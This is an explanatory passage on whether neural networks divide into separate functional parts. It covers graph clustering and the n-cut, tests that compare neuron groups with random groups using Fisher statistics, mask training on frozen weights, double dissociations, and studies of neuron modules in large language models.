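In the earlier example, two units feed two later units, with weight 3 on the straight connections and 1 on the crossing ones. Each unit's connections have a total weight of 4, so any pair of units has a volume of 8. If each unit is grouped with the one straight ahead of it, connections with a total weight of 2 leave each group, and the n-cut is 2/8 + 2/8 = 0.5. Pairing the units along the crossing connections instead gives 6/8 + 6/8 = 1.5, a much worse cut.

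The n-cut divided by the number of groups is the average share of a group's link strength that goes to neurons outside the group. In the example, that share is 25 per cent for the good partition and 75 per cent for the bad one.

Finding the partition with the lowest n-cut is impractical for a large graph, so spectral clustering solves an easier version of the problem:

1. It looks for ways to assign a number to every neuron so that each neuron's number is close to the average of its neighbours' numbers, with stronger links counting for more. (These assignments are the eigenvectors of a matrix called the normalised Laplacian that have the smallest eigenvalues.)
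2. It takes as many of these assignments as there are to be groups, and uses each neuron's numbers as its coordinates.
3. It groups neurons whose coordinates are close together, using a standard method called k-means.

In the four-unit example, the first assignment gives every unit the same number. The second gives 1 to both units in one straight pair and −1 to both units in the other, which recovers the good partition.

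### Trained networks and shuffled networks

An algorithm that must return twelve groups will do so for any graph, so the n-cut needs a baseline. An early paper, *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks* (Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino, 2017), grouped the units of each layer by the similarity of their connections to adjacent layers. When the training data consisted of several independent problems, this method could split the trained network into separate smaller networks. But as Filan and colleagues point out, this line of work did not show that trained networks have more group structure than untrained or randomised ones.

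Filan and colleagues used two baselines: an untrained network of the same kind, and a copy of the trained network with the weights randomly shuffled within each layer. The shuffled copy is the stricter baseline because a few large weights among many small ones can produce clusters by themselves, and shuffling preserves that unevenness. They made 50 shuffled copies of each network, or 100 for the largest ones, and counted how many had a lower n-cut than the original.

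The results depended heavily on the type of network and how it was trained. Some training runs used dropout, which turns off random neurons at each step, or a penalty on the absolute values (L1) or squares (L2) of the weights. The researchers measured most networks before and after pruning, which removed 90 per cent of the weights. The table combines these conditions.

| Networks | More clusterable than every shuffled copy |
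|---|---|
| Fully connected, with dropout or no regularisation | 40 of 40 |
| Fully connected, L2 penalty | 7 of 20 |
| Fully connected, L1 penalty | 0 of 20 |
| Small convolutional networks, all training methods | 13 of 80 |
| VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, all training methods | 10 of 50 |
| Published networks trained on ImageNet | 5 of 6 |

VGG is a family of convolutional networks, and CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes. The sixth ImageNet network, Inception-V3, was more clusterable than all but one of its shuffled copies. Pruned fully connected networks were usually more clusterable than their shuffled copies when the algorithm divided them into 4, 7 or 10 groups, but none were when it divided them into two.

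Even where trained networks divided into groups more cleanly than random ones, the groups were still strongly connected to each other. In untrained fully connected networks, about 86 per cent of a group's connection strength was with neurons outside the group. Training on handwritten digits and then pruning lowered this to 74 per cent, compared with 77 per cent in the shuffled copies. An earlier version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), describes such networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". Casper, Hod and colleagues (2022), in *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, call image networks "often highly clusterable", which is true only relative to random networks.

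The clusters also may not reflect meaningful sub-tasks. Filan and colleagues trained networks on images of random noise with random labels. Networks that could not learn the labels did not become more clusterable than their shuffled copies. When they made the training set small enough to memorise, all ten networks trained without dropout were more clusterable than every one of their shuffled copies, with n-cuts similar to those of networks trained on real images. Clusters therefore seem to come from learning and not just from the training procedure. But random labels contain no sub-tasks like "find the wheels", so a network can have clusters without having parts that perform such sub-tasks.

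*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) tested the link between structure and function in simple networks, where the researchers could set how structurally separate the parts were. Only extreme separation made the parts specialise in different sub-tasks.

### Testing what the groups do

Hod and colleagues tested the groups' functions in image networks that nobody had trained to be modular. Their procedure has five steps:

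1. Build a graph from the weights or from the activations.
2. Cluster it, either across the whole network at once or one layer at a time, into 16 clusters for small networks and 32 for networks trained on ImageNet.
3. Split any cluster that spans several layers into one group per layer, because layers at different depths tend to represent different things.
4. For each group, draw 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.
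5. Measure the real group and the 19 random ones in the same way, and record where the real group ranks.

They left out groups of a single neuron and groups that made up a whole layer. Combining the two kinds of graph with the two ways of clustering gave four partitions of each network.

The researchers measured two properties. The first, *importance*, is how much the network depends on the group. To measure it, they set all weights into and out of the group to zero and recorded how many percentage points of accuracy the network lost on test images.

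*Coherence* is how far the group's neurons work on the same thing, and they measured it in three ways:

- **Class-wise range.** They computed the loss of accuracy for each class separately and subtracted the smallest loss from the largest. If removing a group costs 30 points on cats and 2 on trucks, the range is 28. A high range suggests that the group serves particular classes.
- **Visualization score.** They made a feature visualization of the whole group and recorded the total activation it reached. A high score suggests that the neurons respond to related features.
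- **Output entropy.** They fed that image to the network and measured how widely it spread its probability over the classes. Low entropy means that the image points to one or a few classes.

The visualization score avoids one weakness of feature visualization because nobody has to interpret a picture, but it still measures only an extreme response. It also adds up absolute values, so an image that makes half the group's activations strongly negative can score as high as one that makes them all strongly positive.

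### The Fisher statistic

Each group's rank becomes a percentile, with low values for groups that are more important or coherent than the random ones. A group that beats all 19 gets 0.025, a group that beats 18 gets 0.075, and so on in steps of 0.05 up to 0.975 for a group that loses to all of them. The Fisher statistic combines the percentiles of a network's *n* groups:

Fisher statistic = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*

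If the clustering were no better than chance, all 20 percentiles would be equally likely. The average of −ln *p* over these 20 values is 0.98, so a statistic above 0.98 means the groups did better than chance.

Suppose a network has four groups, and 0, 2, 8 and 15 of the random groups beat them, respectively. The four groups' percentiles *p* are 0.025, 0.125, 0.425 and 0.775, and the values of −ln *p* are 3.69, 2.08, 0.86 and 0.25. These values add up to 6.88, and dividing by 4 gives a statistic of 1.72.

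This is well above 0.98, but it comes from only four groups. Doubling the sum gives 13.76, which can be compared with a chi-squared distribution with 2*n* = 8 degrees of freedom to find the probability of a result at least this high by chance. That probability, the *p* value, is about 0.09, which is not significant by the usual standard. A Fisher statistic can't be judged without knowing the number of groups, because 40 groups with the same spread of percentiles would also give 1.72, but with a *p* value below 0.001.

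Hod and colleagues trained five copies of each of the smaller networks and averaged the statistics. After correcting for the large number of tests, they counted a result as significant if its *p* value was 0.025 or less.

### Results by network

The table gives the range of Fisher statistics across each network's four partitions. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits, and ResNet18 is another convolutional network. A dash means the study did not report that test.

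| Network and training data | Accuracy drop | Class-wise range | Visualization score | Output entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.46–2.13 | 0.91–1.03 | 1.21–1.36 | 0.92–1.23 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 1.10–1.73 | 0.70–0.94 | 1.02–1.10 | 0.90–0.99 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.15–1.56 | 0.97–2.12 | 1.00–2.67 | 0.97–1.12 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 1.66–2.54 | 0.49–0.70 | 1.72–1.90 | 0.98–1.19 |
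| VGG-19, ImageNet | – | – | 1.87–2.23 | 0.98–1.10 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 1.29–1.42 | 0.92–1.13 | – | – |

The groups of neurons were more important than random groups in almost every case. The accuracy-drop statistics ranged from 1.10 to 2.54, and 19 of the 20 were significant. The exception was one partition of the small convolutional network.

The visualization score was significantly above chance in 15 of 20 cases, but never in the small convolutional network. The highest scores, 2.34 and 2.67, came from activation-based partitions of the VGG network trained on CIFAR-10. These scores are weaker evidence than they appear because that method groups neurons that respond to the same images, so a single image can be expected to activate them together. The weight-based partitions of the same network scored only 1.46 and 1.00. The results for VGG-16 and VGG-19 are better evidence because even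 their weight-based groups scored between 1.72 and 2.23.

The groups rarely scored better than random groups on the two class-based measures. They did so on the class-wise range in 2 of 20 cases, both in the VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, and on output entropy in at most 4. In VGG-16, removing a group did more damage than removing a random group, but the damage was spread more evenly over the classes. These groups resemble unit P in the small cat-and-car network, which was very important but not specific to cats or cars.

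This does not rule out specialisation. A group that detects fur would help identify dozens of animal classes, and a group that detects edges would help identify nearly every class. Hod and colleagues conclude that the groups tend to perform coherent sub-tasks that are not specific to a class. The class-based results are consistent with this conclusion, but only the visualization score provides positive evidence for it.

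### When the summaries disagree

A Fisher statistic shows how often the groups outrank random ones, but not by how much. Hod and colleagues therefore also report an effect measure. If *x* is the result for a real group and *μ* is the average for its random groups, the effect measure is the average over all groups of:

2*x* ÷ (*x* + *μ*)

The score runs from 0 to 2, and a group that matches the random average scores 1. A score of 1.2 means the group's result is 50 per cent above that average.

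The two summaries often disagree. Suppose a network has five groups, and removing a random group lowers accuracy by 1 point on average. Removing either of two real groups lowers it by 3 points, more than removing any of the random groups they are compared with. Removing any of the other three lowers it by 0.2 points, less than removing any of their random groups. The Fisher statistic is (2 × 3.69 + 3 × 0.03) ÷ 5, or about 1.49. The effect measure is (2 × 1.5 + 3 × 0.33) ÷ 5, or 0.8. The clustering produced two unusually important groups, but a typical group matters less than a random one.

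The Fisher statistic is high here because the logarithm gives much more weight to successes than to failures. A group that beats all 19 random groups adds 3.69 to the sum, while a group that loses to all of them still adds 0.03.

One partition of the VGG network trained on CIFAR-10 shows this pattern, with an accuracy-drop statistic of 1.50 and an effect measure of 0.68. In ResNet18 the statistics were all at least 1.29, but the effect measures were all slightly below 1. VGG-16 was the only network in which both summaries favoured the real groups in every partition, with effect measures from 1.06 to 1.21. Hod and colleagues count the mixed cases as positive results, because the method has still detected some specialised groups. That is reasonable if the aim is to find a few groups to study, but mixed results don't support a claim that the whole partition divides the network into working parts.

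An effect measure below 1 is also weaker evidence against a partition than it appears, because uneven results lower the measure even when the groups are no worse than chance. Suppose removing a random group reduces performance by either 0 or 2 points with equal probability, so the average reduction is 1. A random group then scores either 0 or 1.33 on the measure, which averages 0.67 instead of 1. This downward bias makes the values above 1 for VGG-16 more convincing.

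### What beating chance leaves open

A group can score higher on importance than random groups because its neurons are copies of each other. Suppose two units both detect fur, and the cat score uses whichever is larger. Removing one changes nothing because the other still supplies the same value, but removing both destroys the cat score. Clustering would probably put the two together, and the pair would score higher than most random pairs, but this would only be evidence that the units are duplicates.

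Hod and colleagues offer two reasons to think that duplication is not the whole explanation. First, activation-based clustering should be better at finding duplicates, but its groups were not reliably more important or coherent than weight-based ones. Second, they trained VGG networks without dropout or an L2 penalty, both of which encourage duplication, and importance did not disappear. The Fisher statistics for accuracy drop ranged from 0.94 to 1.76, compared with 1.15 to 1.56 in the regularised networks. The study prints identical figures for the visualization test on these networks, apparently by mistake, so only the ablation results are usable. Duplication is therefore probably not the whole explanation, though it could still account for some of the groups.

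Alternatively, clustering may only separate strong neurons from weak ones. The random groups match a real group in size and layer, but not in how much each neuron matters individually. If one group collects the strongest neurons in a layer, it will do better than nearly every random group even if its members are unrelated. The groups left with weak neurons will do badly, which would produce a high Fisher statistic and a low effect measure. Comparing the damage from removing a group with that from removing its neurons one by one would help distinguish these explanations.

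For very small groups, researchers can test every subset. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) does this for groups of seven to nine neurons, including one for the plural ending "-s". The researchers kept each subset in turn and measured how far the model's predictions moved from the originals. Nine neurons have only 512 subsets, but the number doubles with each added neuron, so the method is impractical for most groups that clustering produces.

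As with Li and Subramani's circuits, even a much larger effect than that of disabling random neurons does not show that a group has a specific function. In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025), researchers disabled 5,228 neurons that they had linked to grammatical categories, about 1.1 per cent of a language model's neurons. This changed the grammatical category of the next predicted word in 41.2 per cent of cases on average, compared with about 3.6 per cent when they disabled the same number of random neurons in each layer. The chosen neurons clearly matter, but general damage to the model would also change the category of many predicted words.

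Hod and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot be sure importance and coherence are strong indicators of specialisation that people can understand, and that their method does not identify what sub-task a group performs or how groups relate to each other. They recommend it for screening, to find groups that deserve closer study. A weak test is useful for this because it runs automatically and a false lead wastes only the time needed to check it.

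### Training networks to have separate clusters

In most of these networks the clusters were only slightly more separate than expected by chance, so clearer separation might produce parts that are easier to interpret. Filan and colleagues increased separation simply by assigning neurons to groups before training and strengthening the initial weights within each group. After training on digits and pruning, 48 per cent of a group's link strength led outside it, down from 74 per cent, with no loss of test accuracy. The method worked much less well in convolutional networks.

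Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, tested whether such separation helps with interpretation. They measured separation as the share of a layer's summed squared weights that lies within clusters. The share expected by chance is 1/*k* for *k* equal clusters. An ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10 scored about 0.6 with two clusters, only slightly above the 0.5 expected by chance. The researchers then added a term to the training objective that rewarded a higher score. They assigned neurons arbitrarily to four equal clusters and relied on training to separate the clusters. A small transformer trained on modular addition still solved its task completely once every component was fully separated.

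To see what the clusters did, the researchers switched off one cluster at a time, and then all but one. In the modular network trained on CIFAR-10, some clusters specialised in particular classes, and one was both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks. Clusters in the ordinary network also specialised in classes, so this result alone doesn't show that modular training succeeded. When the researchers fine-tuned the language model Gemma on chemistry questions, its clusters hardly specialised in any category of question, with or without the extra training term, and the modular version performed worse.

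The comparison with ordinary networks shows that separating the weights did not cause the specialisation, which a comparison with random groups inside the modular network could not have shown. Golechha and colleagues conclude that the modules "do not yield the interpretability benefits that were expected". They suggest that their measure may work at the wrong level of detail, and leave open whether the clusters specialise in sub-tasks they did not test.

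Separation made circuits smaller. The researchers used automatic pruning to find the circuit, or set of parameters, that each network needed for each CIFAR-10 class. On average, the ordinary network's circuits contained 61 per cent more parameters than the modular network's. Connections between clusters made up less than 0.4 per cent of all parameters, so removing them can't alone explain the difference. Training must also have reorganised the rest of the network. Smaller circuits give researchers fewer parts to examine, though each part may be just as hard to understand.

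## Testing whether each part does a separate job

Removing a group of neurons can do more damage than removing a random group only because every task depends on it. To show that a group has a separate job, researchers damage it and check whether performance drops on one task but not on another. They then damage a second group and look for the opposite result. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation and use it to reason about brain injuries. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of one half of the pattern, in which damage to the brain's language regions can severely impair language but leave formal reasoning intact.

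### Damage in both directions

Suppose a network recognises both animals and vehicles, and researchers remove two of its parts in turn.

| Part removed | Accuracy on animals | Accuracy on vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% |
| A | 40% | 88% |
| B | 87% | 45% |

Sub-networks A and B show a double dissociation because removing A lowers the score by 50 points on animals and 2 on vehicles, while removing B lowers it by 3 points on animals and 45 on vehicles.

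The result for A would not be enough alone, because animals may be the harder task. Both tasks could rely on the same ten units, with at least nine needed to recognise animals but only five to recognise vehicles. Removing any three units would then destroy performance on animals and spare vehicles, although every unit serves both tasks. This could happen even if the intact network were equally accurate on both. The result for B rules out this explanation, because any damage to the ten-unit network that ruins performance on vehicles would also ruin performance on animals.

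Even a double dissociation does not prove that the parts are cleanly separated. Suppose five units contribute 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points to the animal score and 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points to the vehicle score. Removing the first two units takes away 9 of the 15 points for animals and 3 of the 15 for vehicles. Removing the last two does the reverse, yet every unit contributes to both tasks. The damage to the spared task therefore matters as much as the damage to the other one, and the smaller it is, the stronger the evidence that the parts are separate.

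### Training a mask on frozen weights

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, objected that clustering finds groups without linking them to a function. They started from a function instead and searched for the weights that carry it out:

1. Train a network on the whole task, then freeze its weights.
2. Give each weight *w* an adjustable number *l*, which sets the probability of keeping that weight. The probability is 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˡ), and it starts at 0.9, where *l* is about 2.2.
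3. Choose at random, using these probabilities, which weights to keep and which to set to zero. Run the thinned network on one sub-task and adjust the probabilities to reduce its errors.
4. Add a penalty proportional to the sum of all the *l* values, so that a weight tends to survive only if the sub-task needs it.
5. After training, keep every weight whose probability is above 0.5 and delete the rest.

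The mask is the resulting list of kept and deleted weights. It cannot rescale a weight, because rescaling might change the function the network performs. A hard choice between keeping and deleting a weight has no useful gradient, so the method computes the output with the hard choice and the gradient with a smooth approximation.

The method works on weights because two computations can pass through the same unit but use different weights. Csordás and colleagues compare units to wires that only transmit information.

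Researchers can use a mask for two tests. Running only the weights the mask keeps shows whether they can do the sub-task without the others. Inverting the mask removes those weights and keeps the rest, which shows whether the sub-task needs them and whether other tasks need them too.

### Specialisation without reuse

Csordás and colleagues looked for two properties. A network *specialises* if it uses different weights for very different functions. It *reuses* weights if it uses the same weights for the same function wherever that function occurs. An ideal modular network would do both, like a program that has one routine for addition and another for multiplication, and calls each whenever it is needed.

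To test specialisation, the researchers trained networks to add or multiply two numbers modulo 100 (keeping only the last two digits). Both operations used the same input and output units, and an extra input specified the operation. The masks for the two operations shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers, which suggests some specialisation.

When two parts differ in size, their measured overlap can be low even if one lies entirely inside the other. The usual measure divides the number of shared weights by the number that appear in either mask. If one mask keeps 10 weights and the other keeps the same 10 plus 30 more, the overlap is only 10/40, or 0.25. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, so their overlap could not have exceeded about 0.26. Csordás and colleagues therefore also divided the shared weights by the size of the smaller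 mask, which gives 1 in the example, and relied mainly on changes in performance.

When the researchers applied the mask for one operation, a feedforward network tended to perform that operation even when the input specified the other. An LSTM, a recurrent network that processes its input in steps, tended to produce invalid answers instead, which the researchers took as a sign that its two operations were more intertwined.

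To test reuse, researchers trained networks to compute two sums, *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*, with separate input and output units for each sum. The table gives the results for an LSTM that received one pair of numbers at a time, so it didn't need to compute both sums at once.

| Weights removed | Accuracy on *a* + *b* | Accuracy on *c* + *d* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Those for *a* + *b* | 4% | 96% |
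| Those for *c* + *d* | 99% | 3% |

This is nearly a perfect double dissociation, but both parts do addition, which the network had learned twice. A double dissociation can therefore show that two parts are separate without showing that they do different kinds of work. Here the parts differ only in which inputs and outputs they handle, and a researcher who did not know the tasks could easily have labeled them as two different operations.

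The same failure to reuse weights appeared when the researchers trained a network on a series of handwritten-digit tasks, each with the pixels in a different fixed order. They gave the network a new first layer for each task, which could have undone the reordering by itself, but the network still shared few of its later weights between tasks until it ran out of free ones. It shared many more when they started each new mask with a strong preference for weights already in use, so sharing was possible but did not arise by itself. Csordás and colleagues suggest that routing data from different places into one module is hard in ordinary networks because the same weights must both move the data and transform it.

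### Subroutines in vision and language

In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) asked whether a network that has learned a compound rule computes each part of the rule separately. In one task, a network received four images, each containing two shapes. In three of them, one shape was inside the other and touching it. The network had to pick the image that broke this rule. It could do this with one subroutine for "inside" and another for "touching", or by comparing each image with a stored template of the whole pattern.

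After training the network, the researchers froze it and trained a mask on a version of the task in which only "inside" mattered. They then tested the masked network on two sets of examples, one where the odd image broke only the "inside" rule and one where it broke only the "touching" rule. A part devoted to "inside" should do better on the first set than on the second, and the full network with that part removed should do the reverse. For example, the part alone might score 95 per cent on "inside" and 40 per cent on "touching", while the remainder scores 35 and 90. If the network had learned only the combined pattern, neither should score differently on the two sets.

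The study covered three visual rules, built from "inside", "touching" and the number of shapes, and four grammatical ones. The grammatical rules concerned agreement between a subject and its verb, or between a noun and a reflexive pronoun such as "herself". The study used ResNet50 and Wide ResNet50 for the visual rules and BERT-Small, a four-layer language model, for the grammatical ones. It excluded a vision transformer because the model never learned the compound tasks well enough.

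Several controls made the comparison fairer. Both test sets came from the compound task the network had learned, and they differed in which component of the rule the odd image broke. The researchers treated any accuracy below the chance level of 25 per cent as 25 per cent, so that unusually bad guessing wouldn't exaggerate a difference. They trained without dropout because dropout makes networks more robust to the removal of parts. They trained three copies of each network and repeated the mask training three times for each subroutine.

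The differences were generally in the direction expected if the subroutines were separate, and in some cases both subroutines were clearly separable. In other cases the results were mixed. For example, in ResNet50 networks trained on number and touching, the researchers found strong evidence of a separate part for touching but little for number, a one-way result with the ambiguity described above. Starting from pretrained weights made the separation more consistent in BERT-Small but had no clear effect in the vision models.

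The size of these effects is probably overstated. Lepori and colleagues tried several learning rates, starting values and choices of which layers to mask. Among the settings whose masked network reached 90 per cent on its own sub-task, they chose the one that gave the largest separation on validation data after removal. This is a sensible way to look for a separable part, but it measures separability under favourable settings rather than on average.

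### Finding a function or creating one

Training a mask may create a function that the intact network never used. Suppose a network computes its car score as wheels + 3 × fur − 3 × fur, with the two fur terms passing through different hidden units. The fur terms cancel, so fur has no effect on the score. A mask that deletes the wheels term and the negative fur path leaves a working fur detector without changing any weights. Even 20 weights allow 2²⁰ masks, or just over a million, and larger networks offer far more opportunities to create functions this way.

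Four controls help to distinguish discovery from creation:

- Train the same kind of mask on an untrained copy of the network, or on one with shuffled weights. If the result performs the sub-task equally well, the mask training probably supplied the function.
- Train a mask for a job that the intact network cannot do. Success would show that the method is flexible enough to invent functions.
- Remove the part from the intact network. In the fur example, removal can't destroy an ability to detect fur, because the network had none.
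- Repeat the mask training from different random starts and check that roughly the same weights survive.

Csordás and colleagues and Lepori and colleagues both tested parts of a network by removing them. Csordás and colleagues also report that their mask training was stable in a preliminary study. The double addition result is worth taking seriously because the intact network could do both sums, and deleting one set of weights left it unable to do one of them.

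The objection applies more strongly to other results from Csordás and colleagues. They trained networks on SCAN, a dataset of commands such as "jump twice", which the network must translate into "JUMP JUMP". The networks learned the full dataset, including every combination. The researchers then trained masks on a subset in which "jump" never appeared in combination with other words. The masked networks did much worse on the missing combinations, and in an LSTM, the mask removed almost half of the output-layer weights for "jump". Csordás and colleagues concluded that the networks had learned separate weights for particular combinations instead of a general rule. But the penalty on mask size favors any shortcut that works on the subset, so training the mask might have removed a general rule that the intact network used.

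A similar problem affects their experiment on image classification. They trained masks on CIFAR-10 with one class left out and found that accuracy on that class fell sharply, while accuracy on the others fell little. This suggests some weights serve a single class. When the missing class was aeroplanes, the masked network tended to classify them as birds or ships, which also appear against blue backgrounds. But "aeroplane" was never a correct answer during mask training, so training could have reduced errors by suppressing that answer. The researchers fixed the mask on the output layer, which prevented training from disconnecting the aeroplane unit, but the masks on earlier layers could still have learned to suppress it.

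### A contract for decompositions

*On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2026) also uses learned masks, in a more formal test. It proposes a contract that a decomposition of a classifier must satisfy, with one condition on behaviour and one on structure.

The behavioural condition concerns inputs near the decision boundary, where a small change to the input can change the predicted class. Far from the boundary, even a crude decomposition preserves most predictions, so average accuracy can hide serious changes. For example, if 100 of 1,000 inputs lie near the boundary and a decomposition changes the predictions for 40 of them and no others, it agrees with the original network on 96 per cent of all inputs but only 60 per cent of those near the boundary.

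The exact distance to the boundary is impractical to compute, so Lee and colleagues used the margin, which is the highest class score minus the second highest. Scores of 5.0, 4.8 and 1.0 give a margin of 0.2. They took the 20 per cent of inputs with the smallest margins and allowed the decomposition to disagree with the original network on at most 10 per cent of them.

The structural condition requires the parts to differ from each other and be smaller than the network. The overlap between any two parts, measured as shared units divided by units in either part, must be at most 0.5. Each part must also leave out at least 30 per cent of the network's units.

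Agreement with the original network and low overlap between sub-networks are each easy to achieve alone. If every class gets a copy of the whole network, the copies agree perfectly with the original, but nothing has been divided. Assigning units at random can produce sub-networks with little overlap, but they may be unable to classify anything.

The researchers' own method, SAVED, makes one part for each class. It generates inputs close to the decision boundary by altering an image or text representation until the prediction changes, then repeatedly halving the distance between the original and the altered version. It trains a mask for each part on these inputs and the ordinary data. The masks apply to whole neurons or channels, and the network's weights stay frozen. To classify a new input, SAVED runs every part and picks the class with the highest score.

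The table shows results for BERT-small on two text-classification datasets, DBPedia-14 (14 classes) and AG News (four classes). Wanda is a pruning method that ranks weights by their size and the activations they receive.

| Dataset and method | Disagreement near the boundary (limit 10%) | Overlap (limit 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| DBPedia-14, SAVED | 5.2% | 0.363 |
| AG News, SAVED | 21.3% | 0.395 |
| DBPedia-14, Wanda on single weights | 1.0% | 0.994 |
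| DBPedia-14, Wanda on whole neurons | 38.0% | 0.989 |
| DBPedia-14, SAVED with masks started from weight size | 12.7% | 0.922 |

Only SAVED on DBPedia-14 passed. Wanda on single weights preserved the predictions by keeping nearly the same weights for every class, which is close to the trivial solution of copying. SAVED on AG News produced distinct parts, but they did not preserve the predictions.

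Lee and colleagues tested two vision models, ResNet-34 and the transformer DeiT-small, on CIFAR-10. Neither model passed with any setting. Masks over whole units produced distinct parts but changed too many predictions, while masks over single weights preserved more predictions only when they made the parts nearly identical.

Lee and colleagues conclude that language transformers largely preserve their decision boundaries under decomposition and that vision models often do not. They suggest that BERT stores information about each class in a few specialised components, while vision models recognise many classes from shared features, which makes it hard to isolate a part for one class. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly, and the language result is one success in two attempts. BERT-small failed on AG News, so architecture alone cannot explain the results.

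The result also depends on the search method. On DBPedia-14, starting the masks from weight size instead of treating all units equally raised the overlap from 0.363 to 0.922 in the same kind of network. A failure may therefore mean only that the method missed a good decomposition.

Passing is also weaker evidence of separate jobs than it appears. Two random masks that each keep half of the units share, on average, a quarter of all units and together cover three quarters, so their expected overlap is one third. The parts that passed were each half the size of the network, and their largest overlap was 0.363, so they were distinct, but hardly more so than random halves. The behavioural result also hides weak parts, because the others can outvote errors in one part. Disagreement for individual classes ranged from 1.7 to 50.7 per cent.

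The contract tests whether the parts together reproduce the network's decisions, which is related to the faithfulness of a circuit. Its most important omission is a test of selective damage, which would check whether removing the part for one class from the original network leaves performance on the other classes intact.

### Modules in large language models

Others were already looking for separate functions in much larger models when Lee and colleagues did their study. Han and colleagues describe two attempts that led to their own. AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) used a method from neuroscience to locate language-selective neurons and showed that language tasks depended on them, but had mixed results for reasoning. Hanna and colleagues (2026) found some separation between circuits for the form of language and those for its use in reasoning and recall. Three further studies from 2026 differ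 mainly in whether they damaged the modules and what they measured afterwards.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, divided the neurons of three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, into 5 to 20 modules. Their algorithm sorts neurons and text samples together, moving them one at a time to whichever module most improves a score. The score is high when neurons are strongly active on the samples in their own module and the modules are similar in size. The modules had recognisable themes, such as programming, mathematics and writing.

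The researchers compared their algorithm with five standard clustering methods. With ten modules in the largest model, its score was 25.2, against 16.9 for the best alternative. The algorithm was designed to maximise this score, and the result shows that it does so well. In a more independent test, a simple classifier predicted the category of a new sample from the average activation of each module. With the same ten modules, it was right 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with 73.4 per cent for the best alternative.

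These comparisons support the claim that the modules carry information about a text's topic, but not that they do separate jobs. A neuron may be active on programming texts without contributing to the model's ability to program, and the main experiments did not remove any modules to check. The lack of overlap between modules is not a finding, because the algorithm assigns every neuron to exactly one module.

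*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* includes a removal test. The researchers ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts and estimated which neurons most influenced the next token of each. They linked neurons that were influential on the same prompts more often than chance would predict, then used a clustering algorithm to find groups, or communities. They tested communities of up to 128 neurons on new prompts. A community passed on a prompt if zeroing it changed the prediction substantially, but zeroing the other MLP neurons in the same layers, except a few that are influential on a large share of prompts, did not. The community's layers also had to matter to the prediction, since otherwise almost any group would appear sufficient.

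One community of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes the model predict a word that begins with a vowel after "an". In tests on 8,000 prompts ending in "an", zeroing the six neurons changed the probability of the model's most likely next token by 0.42 on average. Keeping them and zeroing nearly all the other 86,010 neurons in those layers changed it by only 0.08. Zeroing six random neurons left most predictions almost unchanged.

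The six neurons partly duplicate one another. The researchers removed them in different combinations and measured the effect with KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predictions are identical and grows as they differ more. With only the community active in those layers, the divergence from the original predictions was 0.06. It stayed between 0.06 and 0.07 when they removed any one of the six neurons, but rose to 4.56 when they removed all six. Testing the neurons only one by one would have led them to conclude that none mattered. In another community, which copies words from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

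Across all communities, 10.3 per cent of new prompts had at least one layer whose contribution a community could explain, compared with 3 per cent for a random baseline. The communities are therefore better than chance, but this does not show that their jobs are separate. The best evidence for separation is that 99.7 per cent of the 20,339 prompts on which the full "an" community passed ended in "an". This evidence is indirect, because a prompt counts only if the community is both necessary and sufficient. Removing the community might damage many other predictions without those prompts being counted. Removing each community on prompts that belong to the others would show whether their jobs are separate.

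Han and colleagues ran that kind of test on six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, using 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. They based the domains on networks in the human brain, though many of the tasks have never been tested on people in a scanner. Each task consisted of paired prompts with different correct answers, such as "The keys" and "The key" followed by a choice between "are" and "is".

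The researchers scored each neuron by multiplying the difference in its activation between the two prompts by the sensitivity of the model's answer to that neuron. If the activation differs by 2 and each unit of activation shifts the answer score by 0.5, the neuron scores 1. They selected the top 0.1 per cent of neurons for each task, which was between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. Tasks in the same domain shared 12.9 per cent of these neurons on average, and tasks in different domains shared 3.0 per cent.

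They then damaged the neurons selected for one task and measured accuracy on every other task. They excluded the task used to select the neurons, where the effect would have been large in any case. The table gives the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Domain | Own neurons damaged, other tasks in the domain | Own neurons damaged, tasks in other domains | Other domains' neurons damaged, tasks in this domain |
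|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

This is a double dissociation for language, formal reasoning and physical reasoning. Damaging the neurons for any one of these domains hurts that domain more than the others, so differences in task difficulty cannot explain the result. Comparing domains is also a stricter test than comparing against random neurons, because both sets of damaged neurons are the same size and important to some task. The differences for social reasoning pointed the same way but were not statistically significant in either direction.

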